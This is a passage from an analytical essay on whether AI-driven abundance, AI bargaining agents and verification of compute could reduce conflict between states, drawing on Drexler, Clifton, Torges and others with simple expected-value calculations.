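Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, hopes that AI will produce so much wealth that fighting over it will seem pointless. He presented the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 article with the same title. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. If total resources grow a thousandfold, Drexler reasons, the difference between getting half and getting nine tenths matters much less than being sure of a large share.

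Suppose two countries have equal wealth and each gains one unit of value from every tenfold increase in its wealth. An equal share of a thousandfold expansion is worth 3 units to each, while seizing nine tenths of it is worth about 3.26. If a failed attempt would wreck the expansion and leave the aggressor only as rich as it is today, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 92 per cent. In a world without growth, where the winner gets nine tenths of the wealth and the loser one tenth, the threshold is about 73 per cent.

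But if the loser could still count on a tenth of the expanded total, the required chance would again be 73 per cent. If wealth is valued this way, abundance discourages aggression only when fighting puts the abundance at risk. Drexler recognizes that his scale gives the same value to doubling a small fortune and doubling a vast one, and replies that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now. That is probably true of consumption, but less obviously true of governments, which often want resources to keep up with each other.

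Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Only one of two countries can be the more powerful, even if both become a thousand times richer. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, presents AI as a contest for that position. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about China, which they say does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Drexler also says that a country can be safe beside a much richer one if defence is strong enough, but his article leaves the details for later work.

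Abundance would do even less to settle a dispute over a sacred aim. No amount of growth would produce a second Temple Mount, and moral absolutists in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments reacted badly when researchers added money to a deal. A government that saw it as a sacred duty to have its own values guide the most powerful AI might react the same way to an offer of wealth. No survey seems to have asked leaders or citizens whether they see AI in these terms, so the comparison is speculative.

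### When AI systems do the bargaining

Governments may eventually let AI systems negotiate for them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between such systems, drawing on international relations, game theory and machine learning. The agenda emphasizes credibility. A diplomat cannot prove that he will keep a promise, but an AI system might be able to do so by showing another system the code that determines what it will do. States A and B could then divide their stake before A grew stronger, and A's system could prove that it would never demand more.

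The same ability could make threats more credible. If two systems had each bound themselves to accept no less than 0.6 of the stake, they could not agree, like the two leaders who make public vows they cannot break. An opponent would also need to know that the code it had seen was the code in use, and that the government could not replace it the next day.

Making AI systems obey their owners would not solve this problem. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that systems can fail disastrously at bargaining even when each one does what its designers intended. A system that faithfully served a government with a sacred claim would presumably also refuse to trade that claim.

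### What verification would change

Even imperfect verification could help. Suppose A and B agree to share the stake equally and to build no system that would upset the balance between them. If A cheats and B finds out in time, B fights while the odds are still even, which leaves A with an expected 0.4. If B finds out too late, A can get 0.64. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.5 to A, so A does better to keep it if B's chance of finding out in time is above 58 per cent. If cheating could bring A a strategic monopoly, that chance would have to be above 83 per cent.

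Chips are the most promising thing to inspect. Brundage notes that a few companies make the most advanced ones, and that large data centres are expensive and visible and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could account for how most chips are used and try to keep the remainder, which he calls "dark compute", too small to matter. But a country can hide its use of a data centre abroad. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with fewer chips, so a harmless hidden stock could become dangerous a year later.

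Patell and Guest explain that a nervous rival would need proof that the systems it could see were safe and that no others existed. Proving the second might require tracking chips across the whole country. Inspectors might also learn how to build better AI, which would give a government a legitimate reason to keep them out. Special hardware could perhaps confirm facts about a system without revealing the rest, but the designers of one such scheme think it could take several years to develop.

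On present evidence, the main obstacle to sharing control is the difficulty of making credible commitments. In the example, B is willing to divide the stake and fights only because it cannot trust A to keep to the division. Reliable verification would remove much of that fear. It would not help if a government wanted supremacy for its own sake, or refused on principle to let foreigners influence the goals of a powerful AI, because verification would only confirm an equality that the government rejected. A government's response to a workable inspection system would therefore be better evidence of its aims than its speeches about winning. If it mainly feared cheating, it should become more willing to accept limits, but if it wanted supremacy, it would need another reason to refuse.
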